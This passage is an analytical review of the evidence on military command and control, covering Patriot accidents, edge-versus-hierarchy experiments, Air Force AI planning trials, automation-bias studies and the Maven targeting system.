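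Hawley based his account on documents, interviews and watching crews train, so it can't show how much each of these decisions contributed. But it is less vulnerable to hindsight than most such accounts, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, although the paper he wrote then was not published.

By 2006 the Army was testing a possible remedy, new Patriot software together with a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters. If the centre worked, it would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the vans, so that people with a better picture of the situation could make them. Mistaken engagements, lost tracks and broken connections were still too common in the test. But Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that the soldiers had not reached the required standard in training beforehand. The test therefore could not show whether centralising the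 decision was a bad idea or the unit was unready.

### The errors that investigators do not see

These inquiries began because missiles hit the wrong aircraft, so investigators can show that a crew trusted its computer in the accident, but usually not how often the same trust had led to a correct decision or how often a crew's doubt had prevented an accident. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but these were anecdotal.

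Fogarty's report contains a little of the missing information. In the month before the *Vincennes* accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of these challenges and airliners received two. More than 1,700 commercial flights a week were crossing the area, so crews were mostly telling airliners from warplanes without difficulty. The records also include one near miss, on 8 June, when the USS *Halyburton* ordered a British Airways flight to make a turn that took it dangerously close to another airliner. That incident left a record because air-traffic controllers in Dubai formally protested.

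Deciding how much to automate requires knowing how many of the computer's mistakes crews caught, as well as how many they missed. Suppose that a computer wrongly classifies 100 friendly aircraft as missiles and the crews catch 98 of the mistakes. Human approval has saved 98 aircraft, but an inquiry into the other two would find that the crews trusted the computer too much, and a reader might conclude that human approval is worthless. If the computer had made only two mistakes and the crews had missed both, the inquiry would have the same findings. The published reports on Patriot do not give the number of false classifications that its crews rejected in 2003.

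## Experiments comparing hierarchies with decentralised teams

Unlike accident investigators, who mostly see the decisions that went wrong, experimenters can record every decision and give the same task to teams organised in different ways. Since the mid-2000s a small group of researchers, many of them connected to the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School in California, have used simulations and a laboratory game to compare hierarchies with edge organisations, in which junior members hold the right to decide. The edge teams were usually faster, but it is much less clear that giving junior members this right was the reason.

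### "Power to the Edge" as a testable claim

The idea comes from *Power to the Edge* (Alberts and Hayes, 2003), a book from a Pentagon research programme on command and control. In the foreword, John Stenbit, the official responsible for the Pentagon's networks, explained the technical basis. A headquarters that sends out information has to guess who needs it, but if everyone posts what they know on a shared network, people can look for what they need. A company commander could then check whether a bridge was still standing without waiting for a staff officer to realise that the company was heading for it.

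Alberts and Hayes called power to the edge "the correct response to the increased uncertainty, volatility, and complexity" of modern operations. Mark Nissen of the Naval Postgraduate School turned this claim into a testable hypothesis, that edge organisations can outperform hierarchies in demanding conditions. A single success is enough to confirm that they can. A harder test is whether their advantage grows as conditions become less predictable, as Alberts and Hayes's argument implies.

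An edge organisation differs from a hierarchy in who has the information, who may talk to whom, and who decides. The economics of hierarchies suggests that these differences may have separate effects, so an experiment that changes all three at once can't show how much of the result is due to who decides.

### A simulation with 40,000 workers

Orr and Nissen (2006), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, simulated a mission carried out by about 40,000 people. Their software, developed largely at Stanford to model engineering projects, gives each group of workers an in-tray of tasks and messages. When a task goes wrong or raises a question, workers in the hierarchy refer the problem to a supervisor and wait for an answer, while those in the edge organisation make the best decision they can with the information they have.

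The hierarchy had three people in command, 200 coordinating, and 40,000 doing the work in four large units, and it held two hours of meetings a day. The edge organisation had 16 units on a single level. These units all worked at once, had many more links between them, and held no meetings. Orr and Nissen created a harder environment by raising the complexity and uncertainty of the work from medium to high and adding ten percentage points to the chance that a task would go wrong.

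| | Edge, easier | Hierarchy, easier | Edge, harder | Hierarchy, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time (days) | 223 | 229 | 234 | 313 |
| Cost ($ million) | 894 | 1,165 | 970 | 1,621 |
| Planned work (thousand person-days) | 819 | 830 | 819 | 830 |
| Redone work (thousand person-days) | 113 | 135 | 166 | 429 |
| Coordination (thousand person-days) | 186 | 15 | 227 | 39 |
| Waiting for decisions (thousand person-days) | 0 | 62 | 0 | 189 |
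| Risk index | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The two organisations took almost the same time in the easier environment. The harder one added 11 days to the edge's mission and 84 to the hierarchy's, so the edge's advantage grew with difficulty. Nissen's (2005) slides, presented a year earlier under the same title, have nearly identical times: 223 days for the edge and 227 for the hierarchy in the easier environment, and 235 and 314 in the harder one. Waiting for decisions explains only part of the difference. In the harder environment, the hierarchy spent an extra 127,000 person-days waiting and an extra 294,000 redoing work.

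The edge organisation was also about twice as risky. The risk index covers errors that affect several tasks, such as two units planning to cross the same bridge at the same hour. It measures the share of the correction work that the organisation skipped by ignoring these errors or patching them quickly. Some of the edge organisation's speed may therefore come from leaving mistakes in place. That might be acceptable when soldiers are handing out relief supplies, but much less so when artillery is firing close to friendly troops.

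The cost figures are harder to accept. In the easier environment, the four kinds of labour in the table add up to 1,118,000 person-days for the edge and 1,042,000 for the hierarchy, yet the hierarchy cost 30 per cent more. Orr and Nissen attribute this largely to overhead, but 203 extra managers among 40,000 people can hardly account for it. The gap might instead arise because Orr and Nissen gave the edge's workers more experience of similar work, which would let them finish the same tasks sooner. If so, a hierarchy with equally experienced workers could make the same saving.

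Orr and Nissen also tried giving both organisations better networks, more skilled workers and more experienced teams. With all three, the edge organisation took 159 days in the harder environment and the hierarchy took 224, so the improved hierarchy was slightly faster than the unimproved edge organisation. They point out that an armed force could get some of this benefit cheaply by moving people between jobs less often.

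Improving only the networks left both mission times exactly the same as in the easier environment. Orr and Nissen concluded that good networks cancel out the effect of the harder environment. But their description of the set-up suggests that these runs used the easier environment, in which case the networks made no difference to the time.

More than 30 researchers had spent almost two decades checking the software against organisation theory and real projects, which is unusually thorough for a model of this kind. But those were engineering projects, which have no enemy, and Nissen's slides list command and control as a relatively new use for the software. Workers in the simulated edge organisation never wait for a decision because the modellers built it that way. The simulation is therefore best understood as a careful calculation of what follows from the theory, which still had to be tested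 in experiments with people.

### Piecing together a fictional plot

ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust) is a computer game used to compare hierarchies with decentralised teams. Seventeen players try to work out who is planning a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen. Each player gets two clues at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, for a total of 68 across the group. No player gets enough clues to solve the puzzle alone. Players can send a clue to another player or post it on one of four shared pages, for "who", "what", "where" and "when", but they may not talk.

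For *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) ran 16 sessions with four groups, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, a leader had four subordinate leaders, each with three analysts. Each team worked on one of the four questions and could open only that question's page, while the overall leader could open all of them. The edge organisation had no leader, and everyone could open every page. Players in both could send a clue directly to anyone, as officers in a real headquarters can email people outside their section.

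Two of the groups could also exchange written guesses at the solution roughly every ten minutes. In the hierarchy, players could send their guesses only to their immediate superiors and subordinates.

Players in the edge organisation gave their answers after 34 minutes on average, and those in the hierarchy after 44. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the two. The difference in speed appeared only in the groups that exchanged guesses. The table converts the paper's speed scores into minutes.

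| | Edge | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Players exchanged clues only | 36 | 34 |
| Players exchanged clues and guesses | 34 | 49 |

Exchanging guesses seems to have made both kinds of team more accurate, but it slowed only the hierarchy. The second row is probably closer to the work of a real headquarters, where officers constantly tell each other what they think is going on. The first row also compares different sorts of people, since the edge players were mainly doctoral students in information science, while those in the hierarchy mostly had a background in special operations or intelligence. In the second row, both groups played under both arrangements.

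The averages include every player's answer, which puts the hierarchy at a disadvantage. A hierarchy can work well if its leader knows the whole answer, even if an analyst on the "when" team never learns what the target is. The hierarchy's analysts could not open the pages containing that information. The statistical test also treated 210 individual answers as independent, although players in the same session worked from the same clues. With only four groups, the results are less certain than the paper's significance levels suggest.

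One group played two sessions as an edge organisation and then became a hierarchy. It answered more than 22 minutes later than in the previous session, and less accurately. In the next session, still as a hierarchy, it returned to about its earlier performance. Another group changed from a hierarchy to an edge organisation and immediately became about 15 minutes faster, then roughly another 15 minutes faster in its last session.

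If this pattern holds more widely, a general who takes back delegated authority during a crisis will slow the force down when time is shortest. An army that expects to lose contact with its headquarters would also do better to start with tight control and loosen it than to start with loose control and tighten it later. But each result comes from a single group. The first group's recovery also weakens the case for edge organisations, because it suggests that a team can work just as fast when organised as a hierarchy, once it has got used to the structure.

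### Forms between hierarchy and edge

*N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) reviews two further sets of ELICIT sessions with human players. In the first, a NATO research group compared 13 sessions played by hierarchies with 13 played by edge organisations. The edge teams were faster, found the right answer more often and shared more information. In the second, researchers used 18 sessions to try all five forms of command and control that NATO had defined, which range from teams that do not communicate with one another to a full edge organisation.

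In those sessions, edge organisations came second to a form called collaborative C2, which keeps team leaders and a facilitator but lets everyone communicate with everyone else. Collaborative teams did better at finding the answer, and at finding it quickly and with little effort. Each form averaged fewer than four sessions, so the ranking could easily change. But it suggests that free communication may account for much of the success of edge organisations, and that a team may be able to get this benefit while keeping its leaders.

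Manso then replaced the players with simple software agents and ran the game 135 times, 27 for each form, with different mixtures of slow, average and fast agents.

| Form | Whose answer counts | Who communicates across teams | Relevant clues seen per agent, out of 33 | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | Each team leader's, on one question | Nobody | 7 | 41 |
| De-conflicted | Each team leader's, on one question | Team leaders, through a go-between | 8 | 43 |
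| Coordinated | The coordinator's, on all four questions | Team leaders, with the coordinator | 11 | 46 |
| Collaborative | The facilitator's or the team leaders' | Everyone | 33 | 116 |
| Edge | Everyone's; the most common answer wins | Everyone | 33 | 116 |

Manso found that coordinated C2 achieved the most for the effort spent, probably because the coordinator received all 68 clues while the other agents did relatively little. Only the coordinator had to solve the puzzle, so informing everyone else would have been wasted effort. Coordinated C2 is in the middle of NATO's scale because its members communicate a moderate amount, but its decision-making is the most centralised of the five types. The finding is therefore evidence for centralisation when effort is scarce.

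Human coordinators did not do as well. In the 18 earlier sessions, coordinated C2 came second for effort but only fourth out of five for finding the right answer. A program can combine 68 clues without missing one, while a person who receives everything may overlook the clue that matters. Rank did not affect how the software agents behaved, so collaborative and edge teams performed almost identically. The runs with agents therefore can't show whether having leaders helps.

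The experiments show how much work free communication creates. Agents in the collaborative and edge forms had to process ten times as many incoming messages as those in the coordinated form, and the slow agents never had time to look at the shared pages. The burden also grows with the size of the organisation. If 17 players each send their four clues to everyone else, each player receives 64 clues, but in a headquarters of 170 people, each would receive 676. Software that sorts and summarises messages could make an edge organisation much more practical, though it would help a lone coordinator in the same way.

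Neville Stanton and colleagues at the University of Southampton, however, found that hierarchical and edge teams behaved much alike, and experiments on the effect of trust between players have had mixed results. One possible explanation for the similarity is that people do not follow an organisation chart very closely. If players can send clues to whoever seems to need them, as Leweling and Nissen's could, they may turn a hierarchy into something close to an edge organisation.

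ELICIT also leaves out the main reasons for centralising. The players have no scarce weapons to share out. The puzzle has one answer and does not change while they work on it. A wrong guess harms nobody, and no enemy plants false clues or cuts the connection between two teams. The game is a reasonable test of how intelligence analysts share information, but a poor test of whether a battalion should be free to fire a scarce missile.

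### Staff designs scored by AI models

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three designs for a military staff in which AI agents do much of the work. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess written descriptions of the designs, and judged one called the Adaptive Staff the most effective. Although the report refers to wargames, no AI agents acted as staff officers.

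Each model assessed how the three staffs would cope with three operations from Chinese military doctrine: a blockade, a campaign of missile and other long-range strikes, and a landing, as in an invasion of Taiwan. The researchers gave the models access to more than 200 texts on military history, doctrine and organisation theory. They collected 90 scores for each staff design, and the table gives the averages.

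| Design | How it works | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section keeps a few officers and gets its own AI agent | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | Groups of agents write competing plans, and a person, probably the commander, chooses | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | A small staff and its agents keep revising the plan as results come in | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

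The Adaptive Staff comes first overall, although its three scores average 4.23, not the reported 4.39. The Relational Staff scored higher for the landing, even though Jensen wrote in an article republished as American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) that the Adaptive Staff "outperformed alternatives in each case". Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest that such a complex operation may benefit more from coordinated human judgement. This would fit the general case for having one person settle conflicts when troops, supplies and artillery fire must arrive in the right order.

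These scores are language models' ratings of staff designs on paper. The differences are statistically significant, which means that the models consistently rated one design above another. Repeating the questions would make that result more certain but would not show whether the staff would work. The models had also helped to develop the designs and list their strengths and weaknesses, so they were partly rating their own output. In three workshops, each with about ten experienced officers, the officers discussed the models' answers. This was a useful check, but the officers did not try out the staffs either.

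The researchers did not score the present kind of staff, so these results gave them no basis for concluding that smaller staffs produce better options faster than today's large ones, though that is plausible. They also had some interest in the outcome, since the Pentagon's AI office paid for the study and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used.

A simulation in which AI agents played the officers would be better, because a plan could fail. But it still would not show how tired officers treat recommendations after receiving many in one night, or whether a colonel would criticise a general's favoured plan to the general. Agents based on the same model might also share blind spots and so disagree less than a human staff would. All three CSIS designs leave the decision with the commander of one headquarters, so even a successful simulation would provide little evidence about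 which decisions a corps should leave to its battalions.

Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative" and recommend several years of wargames in which competing staffs face the same scenarios. Those games would be informative only if they included a conventional staff for comparison and an opponent allowed to jam the network.

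## Experiments on planning with AI tools

Since April 2025 the U.S. Air Force has tested AI planning tools with military crews in simulated battles and compared the results with what crews produced without the tools. It calls the trials DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for a small part of command and control. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a control room, try the software and tell the programmers what to change. Nearly all the published figures come from the Air Force's own announcements and from interviews with people who ran or took part in the trials.

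### The first two trials

The first trial tested software for working out what a force can usefully do about something it has found, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that four companies and the military programmers took part, along with American and Canadian battle managers. The crews worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, and on average they made decisions seven times faster with the new software. The software itself responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid options, with about the same error rate. Because the crews used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half of them the software first would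 have shown how much practice contributed.

In the second trial, in July 2025, six companies and the military team wrote software to pick the best available weapon for a target. Choosing can be slow, because one attack may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. The tools gave battle managers a ranked list, often with reasons. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour.

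Officials disagree about how much time this saved. Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the software 120 times faster per set of plans, or 400 times faster per plan, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of only 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Ohlund was describing the machines' recommendations, so his lower figure does not appear to include the time people spent reading the list.

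Claude also said that some of the plans had subtle errors and would not have worked. In one example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloudy weather. Ohlund said that the software's error rate was about the same as people's, which could be true. But the same error rate can do more damage in software, because a program that lacks a rule about clouds repeats the mistake in every plan where clouds matter. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

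### The third trial

In the third trial, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action. Their tasks were to plan air strikes, reroute aircraft whose base was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal, and protect a disabled, drifting navy ship. According to the official account on DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

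The comparison favours the software in several ways, most of which Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent appears to describe the people as a whole. Picking the best tool after the event tends to inflate its score, because the top result is partly luck. If six equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, the highest of the six scores would average about 93 per cent. Luck of this kind could account for several percentage points of the gap between the software and the people, but nowhere near all 49.

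The people's lack of preparation matters more. Most had trained for Air Force air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand. People forgot or mixed up this material under pressure, but the best software did not. The data were unclassified approximations, so participants could not rely on what they knew from their own systems. An experienced joint staff using its usual equipment might have done much better than 48 per cent.

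The winning company's developers had also prepared the data carefully, putting all the figures into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as new reports arrived, which would take up some of the time the software saved.

The trial was also a poor test of whether the developers had fixed the earlier errors with weather. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, such as an airfield closure. A tool could therefore score well without having to work out whether a weapon's sensor could see through cloud.

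Still, a real war would also confront tired people with unfamiliar problems, and the developers had little time to write the software. The result is good evidence that software can out-plan people dealing with other services' weapons at short notice, but much weaker evidence that it would beat an experienced staff at its normal work. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, unlike the Maven targeting software.

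### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three jobs in one trial, called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how one tool listed possible actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces the attack would need. Six companies and the military team took part, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between their tools. Members of the Space Force joined the crews for the first time.

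Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task at the start, and a week later could do five or six in that time with the software. This is one team's estimate, and the team also had a week to practise. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis of the data was still under way, and Ohlund said only that early trends resembled the previous results. The Air Force has published no error rates for MASH.

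Error rates matter more when tools work in a chain. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent. A later tool or a person may catch an earlier mistake, but a tool given the wrong weapon as an input may instead build a plausible plan around it.

Another trial followed in July, according to a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The Air Force reported on it in September. A member of the Space Force led a mixed crew, which ran the scenarios with and without the companies' tools. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, officials say the trial confirmed that battle managers in both services face the same basic difficulties, but they give no figures for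 speed or accuracy. Ohlund says the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are more realistic, but plans will be harder to score because experienced officers may disagree about which are good.

### People, software and teams

The trials are supposed to test human-machine teams, but most of the published figures compare people working alone with software working alone.

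| Trial | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Over twice as many problems answered; three times as many valid options; similar error rate | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; similar error rate | Faster, by participants' accounts |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | No figures |
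| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50–60 minutes, by one team's estimate | No figures | Five or six tasks in the same time, by the same estimate |
| Joint trial, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the trials, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. She may be right, but testing the claim requires a score for the quality of the team's final plans, and the Air Force has not published one for any of the trials.

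Human review can reduce the share of viable plans when the software is already good. Suppose that a reviewer rejects every bad plan but also one good plan in ten, and replaces each rejected plan with their own, which is viable 48 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the software's plans are viable, the reviewer raises the share to 81 per cent. If 97 per cent are viable, the reviewer lowers it to 93 per cent. A reviewer who replaced rejected plans with other plans from the software would do less harm.

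People who struggled with the third trial's problems would also find it hard to spot every bad plan. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, recommends limiting AI to narrow uses at first, so that people have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. This is sensible, but the third trial suggests that software helps most with unfamiliar problems, where people are least able to check its work.

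### One step in thirteen

Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force distinguishes in developing a plan it can carry out. Ohlund said that the software in the third trial was up to 90 per cent faster than people at this step. If all 13 steps take equally long, the saving for the whole process is

0.9 × 1/13 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 per cent. If each step takes 19 minutes, for example, the whole process falls from 247 minutes to about 230. Even software that produced plans instantly would save less than 8 per cent.

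If all 13 planning steps take equal time, software that makes producing options 90 per cent faster saves only about 7 per cent of the total. A very large improvement in one task can therefore be hard to notice in the whole, as Chernyshev argued about Soviet staffs in 1968. MASH is meant to speed up several steps. If its three tools each make one step 90 per cent faster, the saving rises to about 21 per cent, though halving the total time would take eight such tools. The steps are unlikely to be equal, however, and if producing options takes half of the total time, speeding up that step alone by the same amount saves 45 per cent.

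### Six thousand options

Someone also has to choose among the options. One tool produced 6,000 in an hour, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 17 hours to review them. Ten seconds is also very little time to notice that a weapon's sensor cannot see through cloud. Choosing among options then replaces producing them as the bottleneck, as critics of human-machine teams predict.

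The software ranked about 300 options for each problem, so nobody would review the whole list. An officer who looked only at the top three for all 20 problems would need ten minutes, but the ranking would then largely determine the choice. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander can see the alternatives but gives too much weight to the software's recommendation. If software has filtered out the best option before the commander looks, even a very sceptical commander cannot choose it.

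Showing several options protects against independent errors better than shared ones. If 70 per cent of options are valid and the errors are independent, all three of the top options will be bad less than 3 per cent of the time. But if the software does not account for the weather, all three may be bad for the same reason. Asking for three plans that use different kinds of weapon would help more than asking for the three highest-scoring ones.

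Having many plans can be useful even if nobody reads them all. Ohlund argues that only some will be carried out and the others remain available if the situation changes. An officer whose first choice fails can then ask for the next one instead of starting again. This helps only if the software checks the old plans against the new situation, since a plan from an hour ago may rely on an aircraft that has since landed.

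### Who may approve the plan

None of these trials measured whether authority moved between levels of command. The Air Force published how quickly plans were produced and sometimes how good they were, but not which level would have approved each plan or whether that changed when crews had the software.

Ohlund's description of MASH suggests that the software lets junior crews propose options they could not have proposed before, but does not change who has formal authority. He said that an air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon, and that the job is to "package the options for the general", who still decides.

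In Garicano's theory, such software could move decisions up or down the chain of command. One sergeant in the second trial said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. When he needed to investigate something, he said, he thought first of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job at less risk. Software that lists such alternatives makes it easier for him to decide without help. But it also prepares a tidy list for the general, which makes it easier for the sergeant to ask for a decision.

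The number of proposals might determine whether AI planning tools move authority down the chain of command. Suppose a general receives ten proposals an hour and spends five minutes on each. If crews become five times as productive, the general receives 50 an hour, which would take more than four hours to review. The general would have to delegate some of the decisions, spend only about a minute on each proposal, or let software approve the simpler ones. Only delegation would move authority down. To find out which of the three is most likely, the Air Force could add a crew to its experiments to play the higher headquarters, let that crew choose what to delegate, and record who or what approved each plan with and without the AI planning tools.

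### How people treat the software's advice

After the second trial, Claude said that a person would have to check the software's plans for the foreseeable future. This check fails if the person too often accepts bad advice or rejects good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received an opinion, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the opinion was right.

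People who knew least about AI changed their answers after about 20 per cent of the AI's opinions, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that they become careful as they learn more. The differences are fairly small, though, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants had averaged 53 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers.

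In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were no older than 25. The researchers estimate that on the easier pictures, where careful people could check the advice themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent. The cadets also scored higher in practice, 77 per cent against 52, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

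They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that people distrust AI much more often than they trust it too much. This figure is probably misleading. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included such advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of these trials, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the same from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

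For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran a larger experiment, in which they built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was larger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

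This is the best evidence so far that soldiers do not automatically defer to a targeting system. But they could trust a machine less than an officer and still trust both too much. If participants approved 90 per cent of the bad targets proposed by officers and 80 per cent of those proposed by the machine, they would show an aversion to the machine and still approve most of its mistakes. An experiment also can't easily reproduce weeks of approving targets under pressure to produce more of them.

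It is also unclear whether closing the gap with more information is an improvement. Battle managers in the second DASH trial said they had more confidence in the software when it explained its rankings, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

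In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A planning tool that is right 97 per cent of the time could have a different effect. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose officers check 100 plans from a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time and, expecting mistakes, catch 27 of the 30 bad ones. With a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time, they might relax and catch only one of three. Two bad plans would get through instead of three, but the officers would be much worse at finding them.

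## Observation of AI systems in use

Armies at war give every headquarters the best tools they have, so observers can rarely compare a unit that uses the software with a similar one that doesn't. Observers rely on commanders, the companies that sell the systems, anonymous officers and journalists, and much of the information they need is secret. Their evidence can show what work a system does, who approves the result and roughly at which echelon. It is much weaker on whether the system made an operation faster or more accurate.

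### How Maven handles a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. The American company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project and now covers most of the work between noticing a target and firing at it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of such systems: ingest, generate, enable, share, automate and interface.

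Suppose a satellite photographs a clearing where an enemy rocket launcher may be hidden. Maven takes in the image along with intelligence reports, radar data and the positions of friendly units (ingest). Its software marks the possible launcher, ranks it against other targets and suggests which batteries could hit it (generate). An analyst and an artillery officer can each set up a display for their own job (enable) while working from the same data (share). Once a person approves the strike, Maven writes the fire order (automate) and sends it to the artillery's own computer, so nobody has to retype the coordinates (interface).

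*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the software passes each strike request to the chain of command for approval. This places the decision at about level 5 on the ten-point scale used for Patriot. The software does not determine how far up a request has to go, so an army could let a battalion approve it or send every request to the theatre commander. SAGE's designers had also promised this flexibility.

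### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It comes from Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice. The corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Probasco concluded that the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, could match the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

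The study gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell, so it is unclear what the corps matched. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, while the corps was running exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The figure of 2,000 is close to common estimates for the whole air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, and may include people who spent the war on other work. The 20 do not seem to include the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software. The later *Beyond Targeting* makes a firmer claim, that the earlier work "required" 2,000 people.

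Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a different comparison with the same war in a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for Iraq, and that one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in Iran in two weeks. Planning would then be 1,300 to 2,600 times more efficient per target, far beyond the hundredfold saving at the corps. A person working two 40-hour weeks would have about 2.4 minutes per target. Nobody can investigate a target from scratch in that time, so other people must have done much of the work earlier.

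Maven probably still saves a lot of labour, because without it the Army's artillery staffs had no easy access to satellite images and copied data between systems by hand. But reducing clerical work doesn't mean that people can judge targets a hundred times faster. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared these decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

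The comparison is also between different echelons, since the 2003 cell served a whole theatre and the 2022 cell served one corps. If a corps can now do this work with 20 people, that supports Kaushal's expectation that AI will let planning move to lower levels, though the theatre commander could still keep approval authority.

### From one corps to every command

The corps's first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to its targeting. According to CSET's study, Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters that year. By early 2026, every American combatant command had Maven licences. These commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region or provide a service such as transport.

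On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained the memo, which set a deadline of the end of September. That month, ExecutiveGov (2026) reported, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems and was gaining uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting.

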